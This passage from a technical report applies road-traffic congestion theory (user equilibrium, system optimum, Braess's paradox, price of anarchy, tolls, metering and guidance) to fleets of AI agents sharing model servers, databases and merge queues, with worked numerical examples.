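# Congestion-aware routing for fleets of AI agents and what road traffic control can teach it

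## What a fleet of agents shares and how traffic can be steered

Congestion-aware routing means choosing paths through a network by taking into account how busy each one is. The idea comes from road traffic, which engineers have studied this way since the 1950s. Each driver who joins a crowded road delays the drivers behind but doesn't experience that delay, so drivers who each choose sensibly for themselves can still get a poor result as a group.

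Something similar now happens among AI agents. An agent is an AI system, usually a language model running in a loop, that carries out a task by calling models and tools over many steps. Many agents running at the same time make up a fleet, whether they belong to one operator or to several. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Token Economics for LLM Agents*, give a sense of the growth: OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, handled 0.4 trillion tokens a week in December 2024 and 27 trillion in March 2026. (Tokens are the word fragments in which language models read and write.)

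The agents in a fleet use the same model servers, tools, databases, code repositories and usage quotas, which together form their shared workspace. An endpoint is any address in this workspace that answers requests, such as a model server or a tool.

### One agent, one task

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent sends the request to a model server, and the model replies with an instruction to use a tool, for example to open a file or run the test. The agent does so, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the server. It repeats this until the job is done. It may also query a database to find the record that triggers the failure. At the end, it submits its change for merging into the repository, the shared store of the project's code.

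*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded some 350,000 model calls from the everyday work of 43 developers with two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. A developer's request led on average to 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls and took 4.3 minutes. A few very long jobs raise these averages, but half of the requests needed two tool calls or fewer. The median model call had about 119,000 input tokens that the server had already processed, 875 new input tokens and 214 output tokens. Servers keep a cache of intermediate results for earlier text, so they only need to process the new tokens.

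### Fifty at once

Latency is the time from sending a request to getting the answer. Throughput is the work an endpoint completes per minute or hour, and capacity is the highest throughput it can sustain. When agents send requests faster than the endpoint's capacity allows, the surplus waits in a queue and latency rises. An endpoint's latency function gives its latency at each level of use.

If the developer's company ran fifty such agents, each starting a new task as soon as it finished the last, they would make about 100 model calls a minute at the average pace in the trace of Zhu and colleagues. The median call would understate their total load, because a minority of calls bring in very large amounts of new text. Dividing the trace's totals by its number of calls gives a mean of about 6,600 new input tokens per call. The fifty agents would then send roughly 670,000 new tokens a minute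 and reread about 15 million from the cache.

Agents queue first at their organisation's token quota. The lowest standard tier in Anthropic's *Rate limits* gives a whole organisation 2 million new input tokens a minute on Claude Opus 5.5 and 500,000 on Claude Fable 5, which is enough for the fifty agents on Opus 5.5 but not on Fable 5. Tokens read from the cache do not count towards the limit. If the cache failed, the same fifty agents would need nearly 16 million tokens a minute, more than the highest standard tier allows on either model. This is a rough estimate, and real fleets work in bursts, but it shows how much of an agent's apparent capacity depends on the cache.

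The second place to look is server memory, which holds the cache. vLLM's *Optimization and Tuning* explains that when memory fills up, this widely used program for running models interrupts some requests and recomputes them later, which adds latency. Agents are especially exposed to this because their part of the cache sits idle while they run tools. *CONCUR* (2026) describes how a server that discards the least recently used entries removes these idle ones, then has to rebuild them when the agent returns. In *Serving Agentic Robot Fleets* (2026), a server took 0.27 seconds to begin answering a 130,000-token conversation that was still in the cache, and 5.32 seconds when it no longer was. The same experiments put between 8 and 48 virtual robots on one server, and past a certain number, adding robots reduced the total work completed.

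Queues form in databases for another reason, which is locking. In PostgreSQL, a common database system, a program that locks a row to change it prevents other programs from changing that row until its transaction ends. Ordinary software holds such locks for milliseconds. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may take minutes between reading a value and changing it, and if it holds the lock for that time, every other program that needs to change that row has to wait. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) argues that agents can also send a database far more queries for a single task than any person could, and that many of those queries are probably wasted.

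Last comes the merge. A merge queue admits changes to the main code one after another, and GitHub, which hosts code for many software projects, has itself called its version a branch ["traffic controller"](GitHub). As

When GitHub (2023) released its merge queue, it explained that engineers who merge straight into a busy branch can run into conflicts and then a cycle of rework. According to GitHub's *Managing a merge queue*, the queue is first in, first out and tests each change together with those ahead of it. An administrator sets how many tests may run at once. With two at a time and ten minutes per test, the queue can handle twelve changes an hour. If fifty agents all finish together, the last change waits more than four hours, and longer if one near the front fails, because the queue then has to retest those behind it.

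The machines that run the tools can also become overloaded, and the resource that runs out first depends on the task. In *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026), a twelvefold increase in load left question answering with local retrieval short of processor time and one coding benchmark short of disk.

### Roads and workspaces

The likeness to road traffic is close enough to be useful, and it fails in places that matter later.

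| On the road | In the workspace | Where the likeness is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Endpoint | An endpoint can turn a request away |
| Trip | Task | A task visits many endpoints, some of them dozens of times |
| Driver | Agent | Many agents may be copies of one model |
| Traffic authority | Operator | An operator may own all the agents; a traffic authority owns few of the cars |

"Operator" covers two roles. One company may run the endpoints and another the agents, or a single company may run both.

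A car on a jammed road stays in the jam, whereas a busy endpoint may refuse a request with an error. This sheds load at once but only postpones the demand, since the agent will try again. If many agents retry together, they collide again. OpenAI counts refused requests against a customer's per-minute limit, so retrying rapidly does not help. It advises adding a small random delay before each retry so that clients do not all return at once.

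Agents also carry state: the conversation so far, the files they have changed and the results they have gathered. An agent that fails may lose all of it, whereas a driver who turns back loses only some time. In *HIVEMIND*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) started eleven coding agents on one account in April 2026, and three failed with connection errors after using about 45,000 tokens each. They estimate that starting the agents five seconds apart would have saved all three. Rerouting an agent can also add work, because its cached conversation is held in one server's memory and a less busy server may have to process the whole conversation again.

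An agent takes up capacity even while it waits, like a car parked in a traffic lane. Sreenivasa (2026), in *Held While Waiting*, found that 1,000 conversations on an Amazon service reserve 1,000 virtual machines, one each, to do work that 2 to 15 processor cores could handle. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, observed that sessions in commercial use hold their state for minutes to hours between steps.

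Drivers can see brake lights, and people who share a computer usually notice when it slows down and can talk to one another about it. *ToolSched* (2026) observes that an agent working in its own container (a walled-off part of the machine) has by default no sign that other agents exist. The agent is also almost insensitive to how long its tools take, because their results reach the model as plain text.

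Copies of one model are also more alike than drivers, who differ in habit, patience and local knowledge. If fifty copies read the same report that server B is quiet, they may all pick server B. Traffic engineers call this herding when drivers do it. The similarity might also help, since an instruction that works on one copy may well work on the rest. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is stronger.

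### Four instruments

Traffic can be steered in four ways, which differ in how much choice they leave to the traveller.

Under assignment, a controller decides which route or endpoint each user takes and enforces the decision. Roads have few pure cases. The closest in *Active Traffic Management*, an overview by the US Federal Highway Administration, is lane control, in which overhead signals open and close individual lanes. Assignment is easy to build for agents. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested teams of agents that shared one token budget, and in one version they added a lead agent that alone had the tools for changing jobs.

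In another version, the lead could only give guidance, which is information or advice that each user may follow or ignore. On the road, guidance includes route information on overhead signs, which FHWA's *Glossary* lists as dynamic rerouting. The share of users who follow guidance is called compliance. OpenAI gives its customers guidance when it recommends that traffic above 1 million input tokens a minute grow by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. Customers have a reason to comply, because the service can refuse requests from a customer whose traffic grows too quickly, even one still within its limits.

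Metering limits how many vehicles or calls may enter at a time; in computing it is usually called admission control. On roads, the main example is the ramp meter, a traffic signal on the slip road to a motorway that releases vehicles a few at a time. Chicago had the first in the 1960s. FHWA's *Ramp Metering* explains that the signals prevent the flow from breaking down by holding demand near the road's capacity. Metering may also help a model server whose throughput falls once its cache overflows. Anthropic meters with a "token bucket", an allowance that refills continuously and that each call draws on. A call made when the bucket is empty gets an error, often with the number of seconds to wait. Unlike a ramp meter, which holds vehicles in order on the ramp, a token bucket keeps no queue, so agents have to wait and retry on their own.

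A toll puts a price on the crowded route. The textbook version, the marginal-cost toll, charges each driver for the delay they cause everyone else. If an extra car delays each of 300 drivers by one second, its driver pays for 300 seconds of delay. Real tolls are cruder, such as the dynamic tolls on the US 36 express lanes between Denver and Boulder, which change with conditions. For agents, the equivalent would be a price per token that rises while a server's queue is long, rather than a flat price. OpenAI sells something closer to an express lane, letting large customers who keep running into its limits on rapid growth pay for more predictable capacity.

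### Who owns the agents

An operator who owns every agent in a fleet can assign their traffic freely. If sending one of fifty agents to a slower server saves the others more time in total than that agent loses, the operator benefits from the net saving. The operator can therefore aim directly for the system optimum, the division of traffic that minimizes total time across all agents.

Like drivers, agents that work for different clients each pursue their own task. If one takes a slower server to ease congestion for the others, its client waits longer. Without coordination, such agents may move towards a user equilibrium, in which no agent can shorten its time by changing route alone. This can be worse for all of them than a coordinated choice of routes.

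*Worse Together* measured how much value can be lost when each agent acts for a different user. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers each wanted jobs run overnight on a shared token budget too small for all of them. With Claude Opus 5, a single coordinator agent acting for everyone achieved 64% of the best possible value. When each researcher had their own agent, the agents achieved 30% if they could exchange messages and 7% if they could not. Many agents never acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In a second setting, four users' agents competed for a merge queue before a release deadline. The gap was smaller, with the team achieving 81% of the best possible value and the coordinator 92%.

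Those gaps reflect more than selfishness, since a coordinator also sees every request at once and no team member does. In the merge setting, Opus 5 agents that were told the release manager's order of priority did about as well as a team with a lead, and both beat the coordinator. A shared ranking made up for much of the loss from divided ownership. However, the users' requests in these tests competed only mildly, and Paliskara and colleagues chose them so that useful compromises existed. Clients with money at stake might be less willing to accept someone else's ranking.

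Most real arrangements have more than one layer of control. Anthropic cannot tell its customers' agents what to do, so it limits each organisation's rate of use. The organisation can then divide its allowance as it chooses. In Anthropic's example, a company with a limit of 40,000 input tokens a minute caps one workspace at 30,000 so that the others always have some left. The provider receives traffic from many owners, but a single operator may control all the traffic within each organisation, so a way of steering traffic that fails at one level may work at the other.

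### The question and the evidence

Road engineers have a mathematical theory of traffic in which drivers choose their own routes, and long experience with all four instruments. This report examines how much of that carries over to fleets of AI agents and which instruments suit which kind of ownership.

No single kind of evidence is enough. Theory shows what follows if users respond to delay in a given way, but not whether agents respond that way. Laboratory experiments test this directly by having people or language models choose routes or share limited capacity, though in small, simplified settings. Field studies of roads cover real congestion with real stakes, but the drivers are human. Records of working agent deployments show actual failures, usually without a comparison group to establish the cause. Prototype controllers show how much metering, scheduling or pricing can help, often under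 simulated load. Other tests check whether guidance still works when agents ignore it or misreport their needs to get ahead, which matters most where the agents have different owners.

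## Theory of self-chosen routes and the best total

In 1952 the British traffic researcher John Wardrop described two ways traffic might divide among several routes between the same two places. In the first, now called the user equilibrium, every route in use takes equally long and no unused route would be quicker. In the second, the system optimum, the average journey time is as short as possible. Wardrop thought the first was more likely in practice and the second more efficient. He found only a small difference between them in a made-up example with three routes, and much of the later theory is about how large the difference can get.

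### Two endpoints and a hundred agents

The economist Arthur Pigou published the simplest case, with two roads, in 1920. It also applies to 100 agents that each send a job to one of two endpoints. The steady endpoint always takes 100 seconds, and the quick endpoint takes n seconds when n agents use it.

Suppose 60 agents are on the quick endpoint. They wait 60 seconds, and any of the other 40 could save 39 seconds by joining them. So agents keep moving over until the quick endpoint is as slow as the steady one. At the user equilibrium, all 100 are on the quick endpoint and the average time is 100 seconds. The last agent to move gains nothing, so 99 agents on the quick endpoint and one on the steady endpoint is also an equilibrium. To minimize the average time, an operator who could assign the agents would send 50 to each endpoint. Half would then wait 50 seconds and half 100, for an average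 of 75.

In 1956 Martin Beckmann, C. B. McGuire and Christopher Winsten showed how to find both states in a network of any size. Let x be the number of users on a link and ℓ(x) its latency function. Among all the ways of getting everyone to their destination:

- the system optimum minimises Σ x·ℓ(x), the total time summed over all links;
- the user equilibrium minimises Σ ∫₀ˣ ℓ(t) dt, the area under each link's delay curve up to its current load.

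The second sum matters only because, when one user changes route, it changes by exactly the time that user gains or loses, so at the minimum nobody can gain by moving. Minimising either sum is a convex programme under mild conditions on the delays, so a computer that searches by repeatedly reducing the sum can't get stuck in a false minimum. This makes very large problems manageable. IMA's *Network Models of Route Choice* mentions practical road networks with more than 10,000 nodes and links and a billion routes in use.

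For the two endpoints, the optimum minimises n² + 100(100 − n), which is smallest at n = 50. The equilibrium minimises n²/2 + 100(100 − n), which is smallest at n = 100. The two expressions differ by n²/2, which is the delay that agents cause one another but leave out of their decisions.

### A toll that closes the gap

The same algebra gives the marginal-cost toll. One more user raises a link's total time by the derivative of x·ℓ(x), which is ℓ(x) + x·ℓ′(x). The first term is the time the new user spends, and the second is the slowdown the user causes, multiplied by the x users affected. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, call the second term the "conscientious" one. All routes in use have the same ℓ(x) at the equilibrium and the same ℓ(x) + x·ℓ′(x) at the optimum. If every user pays the second term as a toll, self-interested choices lead to the optimum.

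Each extra agent on the quick endpoint adds one second to the wait of everyone using it, so with 50 agents there the toll should be worth 50 seconds. With n agents, the wait plus the toll is then n + 50 seconds, which equals the steady endpoint's 100 seconds when n is 50. The average time falls to 75 seconds.

The agents gain nothing from the toll, however. Those on the quick endpoint wait 50 seconds and pay a toll worth another 50 seconds to them, while the rest wait 100 seconds, so all are as well off as before. The whole saving of 2,500 agent-seconds goes to whoever collects the toll. Clients have a reason to welcome the toll only if they get the revenue back, for instance through a lower base price. Sharing the revenue equally among all the agents would be worth 25 seconds to each.

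### Who gets the slow endpoint

Assigning agents to routes achieves the same split without money, but half the agents then wait twice as long as the other half. When delays grow linearly with load, no route in use at the optimum can take more than twice as long as another. This is because ℓ(x) + x·ℓ′(x) is between ℓ(x) and 2ℓ(x) on each link, and its total must be the same on every route in use. Delays that curve upwards allow larger differences.

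The optimum can also leave some users worse off than they would be without control. If the steady endpoint took 120 seconds, the equilibrium would still put everyone on the quick one, at 100 seconds each. The optimum would put 60 there and send the other 40 to the steady endpoint. The average would fall to 84 seconds, but those 40 would wait 20 seconds longer than before. An operator with many clients can rotate who gets the slower endpoint, so that each client gets the average over many jobs, though someone who used the fleet only once might still object.

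An operator often controls only some of the traffic. Theorists call this case Stackelberg routing, after an economic model in which a leader moves first and the others respond. In the earlier example with the 100-second endpoint, if one operator owns 50 of the 100 agents and sends them all to the steady endpoint, the other 50 take the quick one, and the result is the optimum. If the operator owns only 30 agents, the same policy leaves 70 on the quick endpoint and gives an average of 79 seconds, which saves 21 of the 25 seconds that full control could save.

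Under this policy, the leader's 30 agents wait 100 seconds each while the outsiders wait 70. That is no worse for the leader's agents than the equilibrium. If the leader cared only about its own agents, though, it would put 15 of them on the quick endpoint, which would then take 85 seconds, and its agents would wait 92.5 seconds on average. Compared with that choice, the policy adds 7.5 seconds to the leader's average wait and saves each outsider 15. A provider whose own agents share servers with paying customers might accept that, but one customer among several probably wouldn't.

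Even a self-interested owner still helps somewhat, because it takes into account the delays its own agents cause one another. The table shows this for the same two endpoints when each owner minimises only its own agents' total time.

| Who owns the 100 agents | Agents on the quick endpoint | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 owners, one agent each | 100 | 100 seconds |
| 10 owners, 10 agents each | 90 | 91 seconds |
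| 4 owners, 25 agents each | 80 | 84 seconds |
| 2 owners, 50 agents each | 67 | 78 seconds |
| 1 owner | 50 | 75 seconds |

A provider with a few big customers may therefore need to steer agents less than one with thousands of small customers. This depends on each customer coordinating its own agents. If a company lets each of its 25 agents choose its own route, the company counts as 25 owners.

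### A shortcut that slows everyone down

With more than two routes, adding a road can make every journey longer, as the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968.

In the usual example, 4,000 drivers travel from a start to an end through either town A or town B. The road from the start to A takes T/100 minutes when T drivers use it, and the road from A to the end always takes 45. Through B, the fixed 45-minute road comes first and the T/100 road second. The drivers split evenly, and each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Then someone builds a link from A to B that takes no time. The T/100 roads never take more than 40 minutes, even with all 4,000 drivers on them, so each driver prefers them to the 45-minute roads. Everyone goes from the start to A, across to B and on to the end, which takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who went back to an old route would need 85 minutes.

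A fleet of agents could have the same problem. Suppose 40 coding agents must each find the relevant code and then test a change. One workflow starts with a shared search service, which takes as many seconds as there are agents using it, and ends with a private test run of 45 seconds. The other starts with a private 45-second read through the files and ends on a shared test server, which slows down with use in the same way as the search service. Twenty agents choose each workflow, and each job takes 65 seconds. Then an engineer adds a fast tool that passes search results straight to the test server. Every agent now skips both private steps, so both shared services have 40 users. Each job takes 80 seconds, even though each agent's log would show that it picked the faster option at every step.

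Removing the tool would bring the time back to 65 seconds, but limiting its use works slightly better. If five of the 40 agents use it, the average is about 64.7 seconds. Those five finish in about 45 seconds and the rest in 67 or 68.

The layout of a network determines whether adding a link can slow everyone down. Igal Milchtaich proved in 2006 that this can't happen in a network with one start and one end if all its links are placed in series or in parallel. Adding another model server next to the existing ones is safe in this sense. The risk comes from links that connect two separate workflows, as many new agent tools do. In Stuttgart, traffic reportedly didn't improve after road building in 1969 until the city closed a section of the new road, but a single before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

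### How bad it can get

The price of anarchy in the two-endpoint example is 100/75, or 4/3. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that it can't be higher in any network where every delay is a straight-line function of load.

Their proof can be followed using the numbers in the example. They first remove half of the traffic on every route at equilibrium. With straight-line delays, the remaining traffic is already routed in the best possible way, and its total travel time is at least a quarter of the original. In the example, 50 agents take 50 seconds each, or 2,500 of the original 10,000 agent-seconds. They then add the other half of the traffic back in the best way available. Each added user raises the total by at least the equilibrium travel time, so this step adds at least half of the original total, here 50 × 100 = 5,000 agent-seconds. Any arrangement of the full traffic must therefore take at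 least three-quarters of the equilibrium total. The theorem also limits the damage from Braess's paradox, since it implies that a new link can raise the total time by at most a third when delays are straight-line. For the 40 coding agents, the rise was 23%.

For delays that rise more steeply, there is no general limit on how much worse the equilibrium can be than the best total. Suppose the quick endpoint took almost no time until nearly all 100 agents were on it and then jumped to 100 seconds. The equilibrium would still put everyone there, although moving a few agents away would make the job nearly instant for the rest. Roughgarden and Tardos found that, even with such delays, the equilibrium never takes more total time than the best possible routing of twice as much traffic. In *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology*, Roughgarden (2002) concludes from this that, for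 simple queues, doubling every link's capacity helps as much as routing the traffic perfectly. An operator could therefore compare the cost of a traffic controller with the cost of faster servers.

These results assume that each user is a negligible part of the traffic. The worst case is worse with a few large users. When delays rise in a straight line with traffic, the total delay on self-chosen routes is at most 1.5 times the best total if each user can split its traffic over several routes, and up to 2.5 times if each user is a single unit that can't be split.

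Three agents are enough for self-chosen routes to take 2.5 times the best total. They share six tools, A1 to A3 and B1 to B3, and each tool takes as many seconds as it has users. Agent 1 can do its job with A1 and B1, or with A2, A3 and B2, and the options for agents 2 and 3 follow the same pattern. If all three choose their two-tool option, no two agents share a tool, and each finishes in 2 seconds. If all three choose their three-tool option, each needs 5 seconds. An agent that switched back alone would still need 5, because the others are using its tools. All three choosing three tools is therefore an equilibrium, with a total of 15 seconds instead of 6.

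But this equilibrium is fragile. If one agent switches, which adds no time to its own trip, the second then saves 2 seconds by switching and the third saves 4, and all three end up at 2 seconds. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026) proved in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* that this indifference is general. Whenever a finite group of users reaches the worst possible ratio, each of them is indifferent between its current choice and its choice in the optimum. The result holds with and without tolls that depend only on the individual link. A mild recommendation might therefore be enough to break up the very worst equilibria. Moderately bad equilibria, in which users prefer their current choices, can be harder to shift.

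### Roads bend, queues blow up

How steeply delay rises with load matters a great deal for servers. Road planners commonly use a US Bureau of Public Roads formula, which gives the time for a trip as t₀ × (1 + 0.15 × (x/c)⁴), where t₀ is the time on an empty road, x the traffic and c the road's capacity. The textbook model of a server assumes that requests arrive at random and take random amounts of work. It gives an average delay of 1/(u − x), where x is the rate at which requests arrive and u the rate at which the server can handle them.

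| Load as a share of capacity | Road, relative to empty | Queue, relative to empty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.01 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.06 | 5 |
| 90% | 1.10 | 10 |
| 99% | 1.14 | 100 |
| 120% | 1.31 | grows without limit |

The road formula gives a finite time at any load. Its highest power is four, so by Roughgarden's formula for polynomials the price of anarchy is at most about 2.15. For queues, Roughgarden found that the exact limit is ½(1 + √(u/(u − R))), where u is the capacity of the smallest server and R is the total traffic in the network. This limit is 1.21 when R is 50% of u, 2.08 at 90% and 5.5 at 99%.

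The ratio of 2.08 arises, for example, when a fleet sends 90 requests a minute to a server that can handle 100. If every request goes to this server, each takes 6 seconds. Suppose there is also a backup that always takes 6 seconds. No request would be faster there, so the equilibrium average is 6 seconds. The optimum sends about 22 of the 90 requests to the backup, which cuts the main server's response time to 1.9 seconds and the overall average to 2.9. The equilibrium average is therefore 2.08 times the optimal one. At the optimum, requests sent to the backup take about three times as long as the others, a larger gap than would be possible if delays rose linearly with load.

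The marginal-cost toll shows why a small diversion helps so much. When all 90 requests go to the main server, each one waits 6 seconds and adds 54 seconds to the others' combined wait. A client that considers only its own response time therefore counts only a tenth of the total waiting time its request adds.

Roughgarden's limit for queues requires that even the smallest server be able to carry all the traffic alone, a condition he calls "draconian". A fleet of ten servers that are each busy most of the time doesn't meet it. Without some such condition no finite limit exists, although the ratio stays finite if the equilibrium leaves spare capacity on every server. The queue formula also ignores that a language-model server works on many requests together and can lose throughput once its cache overflows. The formula is probably a better guide to how quickly congestion grows near saturation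 than to the delay on a particular machine.

### Simpler charges and other nudges

Setting the exact marginal-cost toll requires knowing every delay curve and updating the price as traffic changes. Several recent results concern how much of the benefit cruder tolls keep.

*Simple vs. Optimal Congestion Pricing* (Jalota, Di and Elmachtoub, 2026) compares a fixed toll with one that changes continuously over the rush hour, in models where commuters choose between driving and public transport. The fixed toll that raises the most money brings in at least half of the revenue of the best changing toll, and at least two-thirds in many realistic cases. If public transport is not much worse than driving, the fixed toll also keeps the total cost of delay and inconvenience within twice the minimum. In numerical tests modelled on a bridge in San Francisco and on central New York, it did better than these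 guarantees, raising 80–90% of the revenue with a total cost at most 8–25% above the minimum. For agents, too, a fixed surcharge on a busy model works best if clients have a decent alternative, such as a smaller model or a later time slot.

The two-endpoint example gives some idea of how well a fixed toll can work when conditions change. Suppose the operator sets the toll at the equivalent of 50 seconds, and the steady endpoint then speeds up from 100 seconds to 60. The best toll would now be 30 seconds. With the old toll, only 10 agents use the quick endpoint and the average time is 55 seconds, compared with 51 at the optimum and 60 with no toll.

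A charge can also be voluntary. *Selfish routing games with priority lanes* (Li, Skopalik and Uetz, 2026) studies networks in which users may pay on each link to go ahead of those who don't. If delay on each link rises linearly with traffic, and each link's fee equals the delay that one user causes there at the optimum, traffic divides exactly as it would at the system optimum. Users who don't pay wait behind those who do, which discourages them from crowded links about as much as a toll would. People accept a voluntary charge more readily than a compulsory one, but it can't close a link altogether.

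The fees have to differ from link to link, however. Li and colleagues constructed networks in which even the best single fee for all links leaves the price of anarchy arbitrarily close to 4/3, which is almost no improvement. Routes in these networks have one, two, four, eight or more links, so a flat fee per link adds up to too little on the short routes and too much on the long ones. A provider that sold priority at one price per call could have the same problem, since some agent tasks take two calls and others take hundreds.

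An operator that can't charge money can still use delay. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* shows that deliberately slowing some links can bring the worst-case ratio for straight-line delays below 4/3. A flat 50-second delay on the quick endpoint would waste everything it saved, but a delay that starts only above a threshold works better. If the quick endpoint took n seconds for up to 50 agents and 101 seconds for everyone once there were more, the 51st agent would stay away, and the average would be 75 seconds without tolls or assigned routes. This is close to a cap on concurrent users, and so resembles metering. However, the threshold has to suit the demand, and it is mathematically difficult to find delays that work for every level of traffic.

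Users' tolerance for small losses can also help. Cheng and Jiang (2026), in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, studied traffic in which everyone accepts a route slightly slower than the fastest. Their example puts ten copies of Pigou's network in a row. In agent terms, 100 agents pass through ten stages, each with its own quick and steady endpoint. If all of them always take the quick one, a full run takes 1,000 seconds. If each agent instead takes the steady endpoint at one stage, with ten agents doing so at each, every quick endpoint has 90 users and takes 90 seconds. A run then takes 9 × 90 + 100 = 910 seconds for every agent, 9% less than before. An agent that used the quick endpoint at every stage would save only 9 more seconds, about 1%.

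Users who don't mind small differences in delay are easier to guide, but they can also settle on routes that raise the total time. Cheng and Jiang proved that, with straight-line delays, a 1% tolerance can cut the total by roughly 10% at most, and in some networks can raise it by about as much. In networks made only of links in series and parallel, a 1% tolerance can raise the total by at most 1%.

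### Where agents depart from the model

The theory assumes that each link has a known latency function that is the same for every user. Model servers violate the second assumption. As the robot-fleet experiments showed, a server answers a long conversation several seconds sooner if it has that conversation cached, so moving the agent to another server adds a delay beyond the wait in that server's queue. Up to a point, delay may even fall as copies of an agent gather on one server, because copies that begin with the same instructions can reuse one another's cached text. The proof of the 4/3 limit covers neither case. However, operators have better data than road authorities, because they can log the length, cache status and waiting time of every request. They could estimate delay as a function of the number of tokens waiting, which would probably be a better predictor than the number of agents.

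The assumption of steady demand is a bigger problem. An equilibrium describes where traffic settles after many rounds of adjustment, and Roughgarden and Tardos suggest daily commuters or long-running applications as the natural cases. Agents, however, arrive in bursts. If the server that handles 100 requests a minute receives 60 spread randomly over the minute, they take 1.5 seconds each on average. If all 60 arrive at once, the average is about 18 seconds. Spreading out the start times would fix that, but no choice of route would. The study by Jalota and colleagues builds on a 1969 model by the economist William Vickrey, in which travellers choose when to cross a bottleneck. That model may suit overnight agent jobs better than Wardrop's principles do.

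Wardrop's first principle assumes that all travellers choose by the same criterion, as IMA points out. For drivers this seems a fair approximation, and Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2004), in *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks*, note that city traffic is likely to lie closer to the user equilibrium than to the optimum. Agents may choose an endpoint because its model is better or cheaper, and they barely notice how long their tools take. An agent that ignores delay won't move away from a crowded endpoint, so the traffic may not reach the equilibrium. But agents also follow instructions, so an operator could tell them to count the delay they cause others, which no road authority can do with drivers.

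Clients also value time differently, which can make pricing easier or harder. Suppose 50 of the 100 agents have a person waiting, for whom a second is worth one cent, and the other 50 run in the background, where a second is worth a tenth of a cent. The best arrangement gives the quick endpoint to the first group. Any fixed toll between 5 and 50 cents will achieve this, so the operator needs only a rough idea of what people would pay.

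If all users value time equally, an operator can bring traffic to the optimum by continually adjusting tolls to match the delay each user causes at the current load. *From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum* (Fujishima, 2025) shows that when users value time differently, the same policy can leave traffic stuck in a worse state, even if the planner can see exactly who is on which road. Fujishima proposes a toll computed as if each road already carried the mix of users it would have at the optimum. For two groups of drivers on a simple network, this toll leads to the optimum. It requires only total traffic counts for each road, but the planner must also know the size of each group and how much its members value time. For agents, the information about groups would have to come from the clients, who might gain by calling every job urgent.

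Finally, the theory treats users as independent. Both the equilibrium and the optimum usually require identical users to choose different routes, but copies of one model may all choose the same one. If two endpoints each take n seconds to serve n agents, 100 agents split evenly take 50 seconds, while 100 copies that reason their way to the same endpoint take 100. Having each agent pick an endpoint at random is enough to avoid this. The split is rarely exactly even, but the expected average time is only 50.5 seconds.

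## Theory of guidance that changes the traffic it describes

The equilibria in the previous section describe traffic that has settled. Guidance reaches users while they are still choosing routes, and it changes the traffic it describes. If enough drivers act on a sign that reports an empty road, the road fills up. A theory of guidance therefore has to model how traffic changes over time and how users react to the guidance.

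### Queues carry over

Suppose a server can handle 100 requests a minute. It receives 150 a minute for ten minutes and 50 a minute after that. At the end of the burst, 500 requests are waiting, and they take another ten minutes to clear. A request that arrives five minutes after the burst waits two and a half minutes, even though the server is by then receiving only half the requests it can handle. The steady-state queue formula predicts 1.2 seconds at that load because it does not include the backlog from the burst.

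Dynamic traffic assignment is transport research that keeps track of such leftovers. Deepak Merchant and George Nemhauser started it in 1978 with a model that divides time into short periods and counts the vehicles on each link at the start of each period. An exit function gives the number of vehicles that can leave a link during the period, and those that leave one link enter the next. The planner chooses how much traffic to send into each link in each period to minimize total travel time. The added realism makes the problem non-convex, so a computer can get stuck at a local minimum that is not the best solution. The original model also allowed only one destination.

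Srinivas Peeta and Athanasios Ziliaskopoulos surveyed the field in 2001 and sorted its methods into mathematical programming, optimal control, variational inequalities (which state the equilibrium conditions directly) and simulation. Broadly, the first three allow proofs on simplified networks, while simulation handles realistic ones but guarantees little. One difficulty described in the survey is that an optimiser may hold vehicles back on a link when the road ahead is free, because the delay helps other drivers. This is a flaw in a road model, since drivers won't wait for no visible reason. But an operator can easily hold back a request, so the same solution may be usable for a fleet of agents.

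Adding time to the model also changes the equilibrium, so that no user can gain by changing route or departure time. The relevant travel time is the one a user will experience, which may differ from the one displayed at departure.

### Choosing when to go

In Vickrey's bottleneck model, there is only one route, and travelers choose only when to leave. Suppose 60 overnight agents each need one minute on a test server that runs one job at a time, and every client wants the result at 9:00. A client loses one unit for each minute in the queue, half a unit for each minute the result is early and two units for each minute it is late.

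At equilibrium every client has the same cost, 24 units. The first job runs at 8:12 without queueing and is 48 minutes early. The last runs at 9:12, also without queueing, and is 12 minutes late. The job that finishes on time joins the queue at 8:36 and waits 24 minutes. Queueing makes up half of the total cost of 1,440 units and has no benefit, because the server would run the same jobs at the same times if the agents submitted one a minute from 8:12.

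A toll can bring that about. It rises from zero at 8:12 to 24 units at 9:00 and falls back to zero at 9:12. Each client still bears 24 units, but the 720 units previously lost to queueing become revenue. Assigned start times would save the same amount without payments, though some clients would get better slots than others.

Vickrey's commuters dislike queueing more than arriving early. Clients of overnight agents may not mind queueing as long as the result comes on time. Their agents then have no reason to spread out, and many may submit at once. The queue still ties up the operator's resources, since a waiting agent can hold memory or a whole virtual machine. To spread out the submissions, the operator would have to charge for waiting or assign time slots.

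### A forecast that stays true

Suppose 100 agents choose between two endpoints. With n users, endpoint A takes n seconds and endpoint B takes 20 + n. When 50 agents use each, A takes 50 seconds and B takes 70. An operator publishes those times as a forecast. The agents differ in how strongly they react, so 50 + d of them choose A when the forecast shows it to be d seconds faster. The published advantage of 20 seconds puts 70 agents on A, which then takes 70 seconds while B takes 50. The forecast was accurate for the even split, but the agents' reaction to it made it wrong.

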